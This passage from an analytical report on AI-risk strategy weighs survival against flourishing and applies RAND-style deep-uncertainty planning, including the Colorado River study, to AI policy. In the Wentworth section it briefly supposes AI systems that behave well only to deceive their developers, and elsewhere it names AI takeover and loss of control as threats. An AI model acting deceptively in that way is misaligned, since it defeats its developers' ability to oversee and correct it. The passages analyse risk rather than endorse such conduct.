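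His third objection is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet bad news, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they assume it is false. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Suppose the chance of survival is 5% overall and 50% if all three assumptions hold. The chance that all three hold and people survive is then 0.4%, so a plan that needs all three assumptions fits only 8% of the worlds where people survive.

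The damage is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together. Competent governments might slow AI development, pay for safety research and make companies share the results. If all three happened whenever governments were competent, and only then, their joint chance would be 20%, the same as the chance of competent governments. A planner should therefore write down her assumptions and estimate their joint probability, which Yudkowsky says people who reason this way usually don't do.

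### What assuming survival filters out

When we assume survival, we exclude most of the worlds with harmful surprises. If survival worlds are the ones that matter, it may therefore seem irrelevant that most surprises are harmful. The invented numbers below show how far this reasoning holds.

| Surprise | Share of all worlds | Chance of survival | Contribution to survival | Share of survival worlds |
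|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 1 point | 31% |
| Helpful | 5% | 40% | 2 points | 63% |
| Harmful | 45% | 0.4% | 0.18 points | 6% |

Overall, harmful surprises are nine times as common as helpful ones, but in survival worlds helpful ones are about eleven times as common as harmful ones. Someone forecasting what survival worlds are like should therefore expect helpful surprises in most of them.

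This doesn't justify a plan that depends on one particular surprise. If there are twenty equally likely kinds of helpful surprise, the one she is hoping for occurs in only about 3% of survival worlds.

She also can't use the filter to judge whether a plan would help people survive. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two types of valve for a rocket that can't reach orbit if its valve fails. One type fails a third of the time and the other one time in a hundred. Every rocket that reached orbit had a valve that worked, so if he looked only at those rockets, both types would seem perfect. To compare them, he has to count the failed launches too. Similarly, anyone comparing plans for survival has to count the worlds in which each plan fails and everyone dies.

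It makes sense to assume survival when judging work on flourishing, but not when judging work that is meant to bring survival about.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's advice but found the talk of dying demoralising. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he instead borrowed a slogan from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two such cards from the forty left in her deck. She has a 5% chance of drawing one, and she should play so that either card would win the game, even if this worsens her position in the other 95% of cases.

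Ladish warns against betting on one clever scheme. He says people who can't find a real out should "start looking for outs", for example by searching for new safety methods or talented researchers.

In a comment on Ladish's essay, Joe_Collman objected that a card player knows her outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she has missed. He added that a plan that does great damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but thought that people inclined to rash, destructive plans tended to carry them out badly.

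Another commenter pointed out that one out might be that the next few turns will be less devastating than the player expects. In that case, ordinary good play is usually better than a desperate gamble. This matters for AI because a pessimist's survival worlds may be mostly ones in which she has overestimated the danger. A gamble that wrecked international cooperation would do the most harm in those worlds, since people there would otherwise have survived.

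A card player can also sacrifice everything for a small chance of winning, because all defeats count the same. A third commenter noted that this isn't true of life. A painful measure might be worth taking if it reduced the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, but not if it reduced it by 0.02 points, even if nobody knew of a better one. A fourth worried that a hundred people playing to different outs would often work against one another.

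### Preparing for an opening nobody can name

Even if nobody has thought of the most useful surprise, people can prepare for it by building what many different surprises would require. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky said he wanted to be able to run large, unpublished machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people. He thought any world with a lucky break would probably need such projects to use it. Even after a breakthrough, the work would take time, and if the researchers had published every step, less careful groups could build a dangerous system first.

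General preparation can be better than a specialised plan if it helps with enough of the possible openings. Suppose there are twenty possible openings, each with a 1% chance of occurring. A plan for one of them would raise the chance of survival by 50 points if that opening came, which is worth half a point on average. A general capacity that added 10 points in all twenty cases would be worth 2 points, and it would still be the better choice if it helped with only six. But if the planner had good evidence that one opening had a 5% chance, the plan for that opening would be worth 2.5 points.

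General preparation can also do harm. Secret research keeps dangerous ideas from careless developers, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. In worlds where the main problem is that companies overlook errors in their own systems, Yudkowsky's unpublished projects might make things worse.

### Doomed, safe and pivotal worlds

Suppose an action is meant to improve people's chances of survival. In 90% of worlds they die whether or not anyone takes it, in 8% they survive either way, and in the remaining 2% they survive only if someone takes it. That 2% are the pivotal worlds, and the action should be designed for them because it can't affect survival in the others.

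Someone working on flourishing should plan mostly for the 8% of worlds that survive whether or not anyone takes the action. These are the only surviving worlds if nobody takes it, and 80% of the surviving worlds if somebody does. The pivotal worlds make up the other 20%.

The right plan for one group of worlds can be useless in the other. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in five years in the doomed worlds, ten in the pivotal worlds and thirty in the safe ones. A survival project should be ready within ten years. A project on the legal rights of AI systems could take twenty years and still be finished in time in most worlds where humanity survives.

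*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI safety research. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive if this works for AI, so researchers who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on worlds where it fails. It might fail because AI systems improve too suddenly or behave well only to deceive their developers. It might also fail because nobody asks the right question. He imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works and he shares the plans, but he never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

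Most deaths may occur in such worlds, but some of these worlds may not be pivotal because the problem is too hard for any feasible research to save anyone. A commenter on another essay suggested that safety research matters most where the problem is neither too hard nor too easy.

People can also change which kind of world they end up in. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) makes this objection to Wentworth's argument that researchers should focus on the worlds where people die. The best way to help may be to make those worlds less common. Suppose trial and error works in half of all worlds, where survival has a 90% chance, and fails in the other half, where the chance is 5%. Research that raised the 5% to 7% would add 1 percentage point to the overall chance of survival. Making trial and error work in another 2% of all worlds, perhaps by slowing development enough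 for companies to learn from each system, would add 0.02 × 85, or 1.7 points.

A high risk of extinction is also little evidence of how many worlds are pivotal. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates this with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell is no reason to accept, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. A "Pascal's mugging" is an offer like this, in which an enormous reward seems to justify paying for a tiny chance of getting it.

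A reader replied that many small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people together made the difference in 2% of worlds, each would account for an average of one world in 500,000, but the group would have raised the chance of survival by two percentage points. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough to take seriously, because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and heads of AI companies. That is a weak reason, since the same is true of millions of people who have no influence over those leaders.

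### What kind of world a rescue saves

Pivotal worlds may also differ from other survival worlds in how good their futures would be. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) considers two theories of human nature, one in which people eventually become peaceful and one in which they always return to war and torture. An asteroid could strike in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. Preventing a nuclear war disproportionately saves violent worlds, whose futures may be much worse.

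Forethought's essay on the two-factor formula gives a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% in a well-run world and 1% in a badly run one, for an average of 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in a well-run world and 38% in a badly run one. If a catastrophe would have happened without someone's intervention, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected flourishing of the worlds the intervention saves is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so saving them is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

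This calculation assumes that the intervention prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world, but a well-run world might make better use of help. If the intervention prevented 10% of catastrophes in well-run worlds but only 1% in badly run ones, about a third of the rescued worlds would be well run, and the expected flourishing of a rescued world would be about 7%.

The link between danger and bad futures may also be weak or reversed. A commenter on Trammell's essay noted that an accidental catastrophe is little evidence of whether people are violent. Forethought adds that computers may be able to do far more with the same hardware than anyone knows. That would make an AI takeover more likely but also make the best futures better, so the worlds someone saved from a takeover might be unusually valuable. Forethought finds this less convincing than the argument about badly run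 worlds, but calls the matter debatable.

### How much room each aim has

How much effort to spend on flourishing depends partly on how far survival and flourishing could each rise. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising it to certainty multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.25. If the chance is 1%, raising it to certainty multiplies that value by 100. In both cases, flourishing at 10% could rise tenfold. It therefore has more room to improve than survival when the chance of survival is above 10%, and less when it is below.

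Forethought prefers to compare the effect of closing 1% of each gap. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, closing 1% of the flourishing gap does 36 times as much good as closing 1% of the survival gap. By the same method, if survival is 1% and flourishing is still 10%, closing 1% of the survival gap does 11 times as much good as closing 1% of the flourishing gap.

These comparisons leave out how hard it is to close the gaps. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, and expects the difference to last because people don't want to die. The US government's usual value for a life implies that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of everyone in the country dying. Some of that money may be spent as the dangers become more obvious, but few people have a comparable personal interest in how humanity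 uses distant galaxies.

Flourishing could be harder to improve because its advocates first have to persuade people to care about it. Improving it also often requires international rules, while a single company can pay for safety research. Forethought admits that if its case for working on flourishing is wrong, it is probably because people can do too little to improve it. New fields take years to produce results, so work on flourishing looks better in worlds where AI with general human abilities is at least three years away.

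### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much difference effort might make. It compares two campaigns for a bill before a city council. In one, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already made up her mind and the members will follow her, but the campaigner doesn't know which side she is on. Both campaigns have an even chance of success, but lobbying the members seems much more useful in the first.

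The model behind this example, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested, measures effort by its effect on the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose some work multiplies the odds by 1.1. A 50% chance of success rises to about 52.4%, a 1% chance to about 1.1%, and a 99% chance to about 99.1%. The same work adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

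To write this generally, let p be the true chance of success, E the amount of effort, B the starting point and α (alpha) the strength of each unit of effort. The model assumes that effort adds steadily to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = B + αE.

Differentiating gives the rise in p from a little more effort:

dp/dE = α × p(1 − p).

The planner doesn't know p, so she has to average p(1 − p), which is p − p², over the values she considers possible. Let m be the average of p and V its variance. Since the average of p² is m² + V,

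average of p(1 − p) = m − (m² + V) = m(1 − m) − V.

The expected effect of effort is α times this amount, and it falls as her uncertainty about p grows. If she knows that the chance is 50%, the amount is 0.25. If she thinks 1% and 99% are equally likely, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.2401 and the amount is only 0.0099.

The doomed, safe and pivotal worlds show the same effect. Suppose p is 0 in the 90% of worlds that are doomed, 1 in the 8% that are safe, and 0.5 in the 2% that are pivotal. The average p is 0.09, and if p were known to be 0.09 in every world, the result would be 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.082. But effort can help only in the pivotal worlds, so the result is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, which is about 94% lower.

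Forethought thinks the true chance of a mostly great future is probably close to zero. It gives perhaps a 10% probability that the chance is between 10% and 95%, and a small probability that such a future is nearly certain. This uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. The reduction for work on survival is smaller, because there is more historical evidence about survival. Nuclear near-misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, but it is easy to imagine people surviving, for instance if technology stalled near its present level. Together, the two reductions roughly halve the appeal of work on flourishing relative to work on survival.

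### What the model implies for a pessimist

The size of the adjustment depends on the author's rough guesses about probabilities. The model also holds only if a unit of effort changes the log odds by the same amount however hard the problem turns out to be, and the comparison holds only if that amount is the same for survival and flourishing. Neither condition is obviously true. According to the LessWrong reply to MacAskill, people who expect doom can hardly tell which actions would improve the strange worlds that survive. If so, effort has less effect on flourishing when survival is unlikely.

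If both assumptions hold and the chances are known, the model gives a simple comparison. With S for survival and F for flourishing, as before, a unit of effort on survival is worth F × αS(1 − S), and one on flourishing is worth S × αF(1 − F). Dividing the first by the second leaves

(1 − S) / (1 − F).

At 80% survival and 10% flourishing, the ratio is 0.22, so effort on flourishing does 4.5 times as much good. Forethought's adjustment for uncertainty roughly halves that advantage, but effort on flourishing still does more good. At 1% survival the ratio is 1.1, so the two are almost equally worthwhile. The chance of survival could then rise a hundredfold, but this gives survival hardly any advantage, because effort that multiplies the odds by 1.1 raises a 1% chance to only about 1.1%.

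The pessimist's ratio also depends on why she thinks survival is unlikely. In the earlier example, the 1% chance of survival came mostly from the possibility that the argument for doom was unsound, and that uncertainty reduces the expected effect of survival work by about half. With Forethought's 60% reduction for flourishing, survival work is about 1.4 times as valuable as flourishing work.

This would change if a unit of effort added the same number of percentage points to either chance, because the pessimist would then get ten times as much value from survival work. So she needs to know whether her work would multiply a very small chance of survival or add a fixed amount to it. Better research on a method that is unlikely to work might only multiply the chance, while a shelter that saved people in some of the worst cases could add a fixed amount.

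Yudkowsky also uses the logarithm of the odds, but to measure "dignity", so that people can see themselves making progress even when the chance of survival stays close to zero. This measure is a poor guide for choosing between projects. Doubling the odds when the chance of survival is 1 in 10,000 earns as much dignity as doubling them when it is 1 in 2, but it raises the chance by only about 0.01 percentage points, compared with about 17.

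Forethought is cautious about its result because survival and flourishing are very broad categories, and the author thinks a factor of two is a small change when the uncertainty is so large. The essay recommends paying most attention to how promising particular projects are.

### Optimism about the other factor

Forethought's rule of thumb is that someone working on either survival or flourishing should act as if she were optimistic about the other. The two multiply, so work on flourishing is worth more in worlds where people are likely to survive, and work on survival is worth more in worlds where the future would be good.

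Applied carefully, the rule changes how much weight each world gets without ignoring any of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments are competent, and that flourishing would be 30% if they are and 5% if they aren't. Someone choosing between survival projects should give competent governments a weight of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and incompetent ones a weight of 0.8 × 5 = 4. Competent governments then get 60% of the weight, although she still thinks they have only a 20% chance.

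Suppose one project raises survival by 2 points under any government, and another raises it by 3 points, but only under a competent one. With the 60% weight on competent government, the first is worth 2 points and the second 1.8. If she had assumed competent governments, she would have wrongly chosen the second. If the second project raised survival by 4 points, it would be worth 2.4 and be the better choice, even though it saves fewer worlds on average.

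Yudkowsky warns against starting to believe a favourable assumption, or continually adding more, but he doesn't object to giving worlds different weights. A planner who assumes survival in order to plan for flourishing makes one assumption and can keep track of how unlikely it is.

The two pieces of advice do conflict when success needs many steps. Forethought extends its rule to any set of factors that multiply. Suppose survival requires four independent things to go right, each with a 20% chance. Under the rule, a researcher working on one of them should act as if the other three will succeed, which has a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky warned against stacking assumptions in this way.

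Which advice she should follow depends on whether all the steps are necessary. If they are, her work can only save people when the other three succeed, so it should be designed for that case. Ladish thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail. But if people could survive by another route, planning only for that case would neglect worlds where different work might help. The 0.8% also limits how much her own step can achieve, so she should compare that step with her other options before committing years to it.

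The rule can also mislead people working on flourishing if their projects affect survival. Suppose a campaign for a treaty on space resources would raise the chance of flourishing, given survival, from 10% to 12%, but would use up diplomatic goodwill that governments need for an agreement on AI, lowering the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. If the chance of survival starts at 80%, the campaign raises expected value from 0.08 to about 0.096 and is worthwhile. If it starts at 1%, the campaign lowers expected value from 0.001 to 0.00096. A campaigner who assumed survival would count only the gain in flourishing and go ahead in both cases.

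## Choosing actions that hold up across very different survival worlds

Weighting the worlds works well when an action helps in all of them, though to different degrees. But some actions help in one survival world and do harm in another. The LessWrong reply to MacAskill gives the example of moving power from AI companies to governments. This would probably improve the future if people survived because governments were unusually wise, but make it worse if they survived because reckless governments started a nuclear war.

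Suppose the transfer of power is worth 10 points in the wise case and −10 in the reckless one. Preserving scientific and technical knowledge would take the same money and effort and be worth 3 points in both cases. These invented numbers measure how good the future is if people survive, and leave out any effect on the chance of survival.

| Action | Wise governments | Reckless governments | Greatest regret |
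|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer power | +10 | −10 | 13 |
| Preserve knowledge | +3 | +3 | 7 |

Regret is the gap between an action's payoff in a given world and the payoff of the best action available there. If governments turn out to be reckless, someone who transferred power has lost 10 points and missed a gain of 3, so her regret is 13. Someone who preserved knowledge has a regret of 7 if governments turn out to be wise.

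### Expected value, regret and "good enough"

Let p be the chance, given survival, that governments were wise. The expected value of the transfer is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is more than 3 only if p is above 65%.

The usual objection to expected value is that nobody knows p well enough, so the decision can depend on a difference that no one can measure. Suppose wise governments have a prior of 5% and a 20% chance of survival, while reckless ones have a prior of 10% and a 5% chance of survival. Then p is 67%, and the planner should transfer power. If the reckless governments' chance of survival were 6% instead, p would be 62.5%, and she should preserve knowledge.

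Minimax regret avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. It selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, which here is preserving knowledge. But it would select the same action even if the planner were 95% sure that governments were wise, although the transfer would then have an expected value of 9.

Minimax regret can also favor a different option when someone adds one that nobody wants. Suppose a colleague suggests that governments take full control of the AI companies, which is worth 20 points if they are wise and −30 if they are reckless. The greatest regret from preserving knowledge rises to 17, because the best result with wise governments is now 20. The greatest regret from the transfer stays at 13, and the greatest regret from the takeover is 33. Minimax regret now selects the transfer, although the planner has learned nothing about either of her original options.

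Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a good enough action instead of the best one. The planner sets a minimum result and chooses the action that reaches it in the most worlds. If she requires only that an action do no harm, preserving knowledge passes in both worlds and the transfer passes in one. If she requires at least 5 points, the transfer passes in one world and preserving knowledge passes in neither. The choice therefore depends on where she sets the minimum, and a result just below that minimum counts the same as a disaster.

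Even someone who trusts expected value in principle has a reason to favour modest, well-understood actions. Suppose ten ambitious projects are each worth 3 points, but her estimates of their value are typically off by 5 in either direction. The project that looks best will seem to be worth about 11 points on average, but it will still be worth only 3. She would have done better with a familiar measure that she knew to be worth 4.

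### Testing a plan in many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have developed methods for choosing actions that hold up across very different futures. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation where experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Survival worlds can involve all three difficulties at once.

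The best-known method is robust decision making. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that it uses computers to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle in which analysts propose a plan, simulate it in many possible futures, look for conditions that make it fail, and then revise it or compare it with other plans.

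Suppose the planner wants to store knowledge in a digital archive that survivors could read fifty years later. She builds a simple model of what she is unsure about, such as how long the power is out and how many engineers are left. She runs it for 1,000 combinations, and the archive is unreadable in 200 of them.

She then looks for a short description of the failures. The electricity grid is down for more than ten years in 240 of the futures, and the archive fails in 180 of those, or 75%. This one condition covers 90% of the 200 failures. She adds printed copies at several sites and reruns the model, and the plan now fails in only 50 futures.

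She chose the futures to cover a wide range, not to match their probabilities, so the original 200 failures don't mean that the archive had a 20% chance of failing. She needs probabilities only at the end. If printing has a downside equivalent to 0.3 points and adds 2 points on average when the grid fails for that long, it is worthwhile if the grid does so in more than 15% of survival worlds. She can decide once she is confident that the true figure is above or below 15%, even if she doesn't know exactly what it is. The 65% in the government example is the same kind of threshold.

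### Plans that change course

Lempert's method draws on an older one, assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. A planner lists the assumptions behind her plan and picks out those that could fail and, if they did, would force her to change the plan. For each one she identifies a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing. She also looks for ways to make failure less likely and to prepare for it.

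A treaty on asteroid mining, for example, assumes that its signatories will still be able to enforce it. A useful signpost might be one of them stopping payment for inspections. The treaty's drafters could make failure less likely by bringing in more countries, so that enforcement doesn't depend on two or three. They could prepare for failure by publishing a model law that new governments could adopt.

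Adaptive pathways add a timetable. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out this approach in 2013, and *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups it with robust decision making as a way of using models to design adaptive plans. Planners map the available actions, work out when each would stop being sufficient, and mark which others would still be open then. Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and a higher dyke takes 15 years to build. The town has to start building by the time the sea has risen 35 centimetres.

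The same calculation is much more worrying for AI. Suppose governments need a law in force by the time AI systems can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that the law takes two years to pass. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Lawmakers would have to start when AI systems could complete tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and the best systems had passed that level by the end of 2025.

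Signposts may also be hard to see. The project proposal *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that where everyone has reasons for secrecy, signposts may appear only when it is already time to react. Planners would then have to prepare for many situations, most of which will never occur.

### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive uses of robust decision making concerns the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation, then simulated the river system month by month in each of the 23,508 resulting futures.

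The goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the Colorado River's largest reservoir, more than 1,000 feet above sea level. Existing policy was likely to fail if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so the danger didn't depend on pessimistic climate models.

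The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulations, managers checked the levels of two reservoirs and the past five years of river flow, and added the next measure on their list whenever these fell too low. In futures where the river was drying, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment protected the lake less well but cost about $5 billion a year.

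In a 2015 follow-up, Evan Bloom compared these adaptive plans with fixed ones. Keeping current policy led to high regret in dry futures, and carrying out every measure regardless led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, though they led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. An early RAND book on the method, by Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, has a section on global development headed "No Fixed Strategy Is Robust".

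Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow was about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough. The region would then need larger changes, such as water markets or new technology.

The states then developed the measures with the least regret. The drought continued, and *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes its severity and length as unexpected. In July 2022, Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s. The study had correctly identified the kind of drought that would cause trouble, but nobody can tell how much lower the lake would have been without the study.

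The evidence that these methods improve outcomes generally consists of planners finding them useful and sometimes acting on the results. Controlled comparisons are lacking, and one method's developers list a fuller evaluation of its effects as future work. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, report criticism that the methods don't fully reflect the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, a plan that does well in thousands of simulations can still fail because no agency has the authority to carry it out.

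Survival worlds pose a further problem because they may work under a different system from today's. The Colorado model could represent a drier river, but not the disappearance of the state governments that share its water. About three quarters of the studies that apply these methods to transformative change consider only actions that adjust a quantity, such as a tax rate, within an existing system.

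### Early uses in AI policy

AI policy work has so far used these ideas more than the simulations. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the ideas to four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, then assessed which government capabilities would help in each.

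One analysis compared several decision rules, including one that counts the scenarios where a capability helps without backfiring badly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

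If the pattern held up, governments could start on coordination before agreeing on how to treat risk. But the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and places little weight on the ranking. Coordination might also be of little use without the other capabilities, because some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates investments that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Technical expertise in government is an example of the first, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs is an example of the second. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction. Another RAND work, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic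 Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly recommends avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping later options open.

Researchers disagree about how binding signposts should be. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to certain events. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing a policy but are wary of automatic responses, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. That record could equally support Mengesha's proposal, since nobody had committed in advance to act on those milestones.

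A badly set automatic trigger can raise false alarms, which make people less willing to respond to the next alarm, or it can be set so high that harm builds up unnoticed. A reasonable compromise would be to commit in advance to a prompt review and a few easy, reversible steps, while leaving more demanding measures to judgement.

### Which effects last

A plan that would do good in every survival world is worth little if the events that save people also erase its effects. Suppose one project is worth 10 points if it lasts but has a 10% chance of lasting through those events, while another is worth 3 points and has an 80% chance. Their expected values are 1 and 2.4. The first project would need a 24% chance of lasting to match the second.

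The chance that an action's effects last depends on why people survived. In the route table from earlier in the report, the forecaster had overestimated the danger in 38% of survival worlds, and AI progress had stalled in 42%. Suppose a new law has a 90% chance of lasting if she overestimated the danger, 80% after a stall, and 20% on the other two routes, which gives it an overall chance of about 72%. Effects that don't last are a much smaller problem for her than for someone who expects survival to come mainly through war or collapse.

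Historical evidence suggests that constitutions often don't last through upheavals. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that national constitutions written since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. Constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, are more detailed and involve more groups in their making.

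Ordinary law can be more durable. Germany's civil code, which governs matters such as contracts and property, took effect in 1900. It outlasted the German Empire, the Weimar Republic and the Nazi dictatorship, and it remains in force with many amendments. It probably survived partly because every new government needed rules for sales, rents and debts, and judges and lawyers already knew these.

A text can survive without keeping its effects, though. Under the Nazis, judges reinterpreted the code's general clauses to deprive Jews of rights. Someone who had worked on the code in the 1890s to secure equal treatment would have seen that purpose defeated while her words were still in force.

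Knowledge and habits can survive deliberate attempts to remove the advantages they bring. *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, studies families in China after the Communist Revolution and the Cultural Revolution, which took land and schooling from the old elite. The grandchildren of that elite now earn about 16% more than other people. The paper reports signs that families passed on skills and values that the state could not confiscate.

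An upheaval can also give old work a new use. When American officials drafted a constitution for occupied Japan in about a week in February 1946, one of them, Beate Sirota, collected foreign constitutions from Tokyo's libraries as models. The Japanese constitution took effect the next year and went unamended for more than 75 years. The people who wrote the earlier constitutions influenced a country they had never planned for, because its libraries held copies.

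These cases suggest choosing work that exists in many copies, that people use every day, or that a new government would want for its own reasons. A rule that depends on one agency's willingness to enforce it looks more fragile. But the evidence is selective, since a civil code that vanished in a revolution attracts less attention than one that lasted. All these upheavals also left millions of people who could read the old books and remember the old rules, which a collapse that destroyed most technical knowledge might not do.

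Durability is an advantage only if the effect is good. A transfer of power to governments might last for centuries, and if those governments were reckless, the harm could last as long.

### Missing futures, disputed weights and unknown signs

Robust methods protect a plan only against the futures that someone thought to include. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but that preparations for one didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. A wider list helps, but it can also be biased. Of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners used to decide which capabilities they needed, 12 involved terrorism. Counting every scenario equally gave terrorism 80% of the weight, although nobody had judged it that likely.

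According to the LessWrong proposal, if several research groups tested their plans with versions of the same model, they would tend to fail together in any future the model left out. Groups that worked separately might make more mistakes, but one of them might happen to have prepared for what occurred.

People who disagree about probabilities can sometimes agree on an action. A planner who puts the chance of wise governments at 80% values the transfer of power at 6, and one who puts it at 40% values it at −2, but both value preserving knowledge at 3. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that this way of working can repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public. It helps less when people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Someone who regards powerful governments as bad in themselves would score the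 transfer lower even if those governments were wise, and no simulation could show that she was wrong.

Sometimes we don't know whether an action would help or harm. Survivors of a collapse might use an archive of preserved knowledge to rebuild the kind of AI that had threatened them before. If that did 60 points of harm, a 5% chance of it would cancel the 3-point benefit in the table, which had made preserving knowledge look safe in both worlds. Leaving out the designs for advanced chips would reduce the danger, but it might also remove something survivors needed for medicine or communication.

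None of the decision rules can help much here, because they all require the planner to know what an action yields in each world. If she doesn't know whether the transfer of power would do good or harm, she can treat the two as equally likely, which gives it an expected value of zero. But if she thinks the chance of good could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the expected value could be anywhere from −6 to +6, and using zero hides that uncertainty.

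She may do better to learn more before she acts. If p is 50% and she could find out what governments are like before choosing, she would transfer power to wise ones and preserve knowledge under reckless ones. Her expected value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3, or 6.5, compared with 3 if she chose now. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 3.5 points and both options stay open. If she doesn't learn that governments are reckless until they start a nuclear war, it may be too late to preserve the knowledge.
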